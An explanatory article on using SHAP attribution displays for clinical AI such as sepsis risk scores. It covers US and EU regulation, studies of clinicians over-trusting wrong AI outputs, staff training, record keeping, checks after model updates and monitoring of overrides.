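Displays for images can be even simpler. *Redefining intelligence* describes a Dutch dermatologist using a tool that estimates the risk of skin cancer from photographs. A mole filled most of his screen, with a low risk percentage in small figures at the side. He considered the mole harmless and said that the algorithm "confirmed" it. If the tool is accurate, the low percentage is evidence that he was right, but this scene doesn't show what he does when the percentage conflicts with his own judgement.

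### What the rules require

In the US, software that supports clinical decisions counts as a medical device unless it meets four conditions in federal law. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. To escape regulation as a device, the software must:

- not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or monitors;
- work with medical information, such as symptoms and finished test results;
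- support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement;
- let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The chest X-ray model analyses an image, so it is a device however good its heatmap is. The sepsis model might meet the first condition because it uses single measurements. But it would probably fail the last one, even with a SHAP plot, because FDA considers professionals unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent decision.

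The rules are looser for less urgent decisions. MedTech Dive reported that FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gives a risk score as a device. Under the 2026 guidance, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for some scores that predict future cardiovascular events, but it still oversees similar scores for the next 24 hours.

For software that could meet the last condition, the guidance recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, method, development data and validation results. It also recommends showing anything unusual about the patient's data, such as missing values. A developer could provide all this information without an attribution plot, which would omit most of it if used alone.

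The order that authorised the ImmunoScore as a medical device (FDA, 2024) also sets conditions for similar sepsis tools. It lists over-reliance and misinterpretation among the risks. Manufacturers must show that users can operate the device safely and interpret its results correctly. The label must describe situations where the device may perform worse and warn against using the output as the sole basis for a decision.

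These are sensible requirements, but a nurse can interpret the salbutamol patient's score correctly and still follow it when it is misleading. Roche, which markets the ImmunoScore, says that showing and explaining results "can build trust". A hospital also needs to know whether staff trust results that are wrong.

In the EU, Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, limitations, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of help but doesn't require any particular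 kind.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date covers uses that the Act itself lists, such as triage of emergency patients. The 2028 date generally covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

None of these US or EU texts requires an attribution plot. A developer who adds one needs a better reason than compliance.

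### Why users may not notice a faulty model

Human oversight works only if people notice when the AI is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this on 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. The physicians believed an AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, they chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

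The classification was wrong, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
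| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

On average, the physicians withheld a working drug from 44% of the "low sensitivity" patients. They also believed the useless drug worked, especially in patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive.

The physicians' choices about whom to treat helped hide the mistake. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 16 recover, but treated only 11 of the others and saw 8 recover. The label seemed to predict success, although the recovery rate was about 70% in both groups. To discover that the drug was useless, the physician also had to consider the untreated patients, and only six or seven of those were "highly sensitive".

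Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the AI may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no warning that the AI was untested. This justifies the physicians' treatment choices better than their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Physicians know about sepsis, so they have more reason to question a sepsis score. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review, found 18 studies in which 64–86% of respondents said that physicians who disagreed with an AI would follow their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. These answers don't cover physicians who fail to notice that the AI is wrong.

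Noticing a wrong alert is harder on a ward than in the experiment because outcomes arrive days later, often when different staff are on duty. If the salbutamol patient gets antibiotics and recovers from the asthma attack, the alert may look correct.

In 2025, Marai's group saw clinicians trust a digital twin (a computer model of an individual patient) without question, although the group knew that some of its predictions were wrong (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, *Healthy skepticism in AI*, 2026). The tool had a gallery of similar patients to explain its predictions. The people who had helped to build the tool liked the gallery, but wider audiences neither used it nor saw its value.

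This short account in an opinion article shows that developers may know about errors that users don't. It gives no count of clinicians or errors, so it can't establish how common the problem is. A hospital's contract should require the supplier to report known errors promptly, and someone at the hospital should be responsible for telling staff.

### Training, labels and records

Staff could learn the example screen from a script that takes about a minute to read aloud:

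1. "The model estimates this patient's risk of sepsis at 35%. Out of 100 patients with this score, about 35 have sepsis and 65 don't."
2. "The bars show why the estimate is higher than the ward average of 8%. Lactate raised it most, then breathing rate. Blood pressure lowered it slightly."
3. "The bars don't show whether the estimate is right. The model has no information about drugs or asthma."
4. "Check the measurements and their times, then look for another explanation. This patient has had repeated salbutamol. What would you do next?"
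5. "If you are worried about a patient with a low score, call the doctor as you would without the tool."

The last line matters because seven patients with sepsis were in the ImmunoScore's low-risk group. A score should never delay a call for help.

Practice cases should follow. *Do as AI say* suggests using selected cases to show a system's strengths and weaknesses, but notes that the best way to do this is still unclear. For the sepsis tool, these cases could include a correct alert, the salbutamol patient, a patient with sepsis and a low score, and a patient with no lactate result. A wrong prediction should come early, since staff could learn to stop checking after a run of correct ones.

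*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, another review, reports a proposal to train physicians to handle disagreements with AI. On a ward, this could mean practising what to write in the notes and whom to call, especially at night.

The screen also needs a short label, because staff will forget parts of the training and temporary staff may never get it. Under the bars, it could read: "These bars show how the model reached 35%. They do not show whether 35% is right, why the lactate is high, or which treatment would help." The screen could also link to the validation results, the groups for whom the score works less well, and the known errors.

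The hospital should save what each screen showed, along with:

- the time, the model version and any correction to the score;
- each input's value and collection time, and whether the software filled it in;
- the risk score, the baseline, the bars and the wording on the screen;
- whether anyone opened the explanation, and when.

The display should be saved as the clinician saw it, because recalculating it later can give a different result. Suppose the laboratory corrects a mistyped lactate from 4.1 to 1.4 the next morning. A new calculation would give a risk of about 12%, and a reviewer might wonder why the nurse called a doctor. The saved record would show that the nurse saw 35% and a long lactate bar. Recalculation could also change the bars if the reference group has changed.

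### Checks after an update

After each update, the hospital should check calibration on recent patients and recalibrate if needed. It should also run the old and new versions on the same few hundred past patients and compare both the scores and the bars. The table shows an invented result for the example patient, in log-odds except for the last row.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.4 | −2.4 |
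| Lactate | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Respiratory rate | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| Blood pressure | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Risk | 35% | 35% |

Comparing only the scores would show no difference between the versions for this patient. But the bars show that the new version relies more on fast breathing, which might make it overestimate the risk of other people with asthma. The team could then check calibration in that group before release.

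Some changes in the bars are harmless. Retraining can shift credit between closely related inputs, so the team should compare the change with the usual variation between retrained models. It should test the new model with the old reference group first, to separate the model's effect from the group's. If only the SHAP software has changed, the scores should stay exactly the same.

The checks have to continue between updates, but they are slow to reveal a problem when few patients have similar scores. If 20 patients a month have scores near 35%, about seven should have sepsis, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 3 to 11. After ten months, the expected count would be 70 out of 200, with a range of about 57 to 83. The team can detect a general problem sooner by comparing the sum of all patients' predicted risks with the number who had sepsis.

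Daily averages of the bars can reveal faults in the data within days. For example, if the link to the laboratory fails and the software fills in a typical lactate for everyone, the lactate bars will suddenly shrink. The FDA order requires manufacturers to monitor performance and tell users about it, but does not mention attributions. Monitoring the bars is therefore an extra precaution and should not replace the calibration check.

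### What to monitor on the ward

The hospital should count how often staff open the explanation, since a plot that nobody opens can't help or mislead anyone. Frequent use doesn't prove that the explanation helps, though. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82 of 156 nurses at a Taiwanese hospital viewed SHAP explanations of their work rosters at least once per scheduling cycle. Nurses who used the explanations more were also more satisfied, but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to explore the system. Ward staff might open explanations of patients' scores more or less often than explanations of their own shifts.

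The override rate is just as hard to interpret without data on patient outcomes. In this invented example, staff at each of two hospitals receive 400 sepsis alerts and override 100. At each hospital, 130 of the 400 patients have sepsis.

| | Alerts | Sepsis at hospital A | Sepsis at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff followed the alert | 300 | 120 (40%) | 98 (33%) |
| Staff overrode the alert | 100 | 10 (10%) | 32 (32%) |

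Staff override 25% of alerts at both hospital A and hospital B. Staff at hospital A are good at recognising false alerts, although someone should review the ten cases they missed. Staff at hospital B would do about as well by choosing alerts to override at random.

The team can detect many overrides without extra clicks from staff, for example by checking whether anyone repeated the lactate or called a doctor within half an hour. This matters because *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* lists excessive clicks and pop-ups among the barriers to using AI. A single optional button could record the reason, such as "already treated", "another cause" or "wrong data". An alert that staff ignored because treatment had already started shouldn't count as an override.

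Outcomes also need careful interpretation. Patients may die more often after staff follow an alert because staff follow alerts for the sickest patients. The alert can also influence the diagnosis, since doctors may be more likely to record sepsis after treating someone for it. To reduce this problem, doctors who can't see the scores should review a random sample of records, as the reviewers did in the ImmunoScore's validation study. The sample should include patients who never triggered an alert, or the hospital will miss harm from falsely low scores.

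Even good records of overrides can't show whether the SHAP plot helps, because staff may open it mainly for difficult cases. Their decisions could then look worse when they used the plot, even if it improved them. To measure its effect, the hospital could show the plot for a random half of alerts for a few months and compare how often staff follow wrong alerts with and without the plot.

Someone should be responsible for reviewing these results every month and have the authority to hide the plot or switch off the score. The hospital should also decide before launch what would trigger each step. For example, it might hide the plot if staff follow clearly more false alerts with it than without it, and switch off the score if its calibration fails and the team can't correct it quickly.
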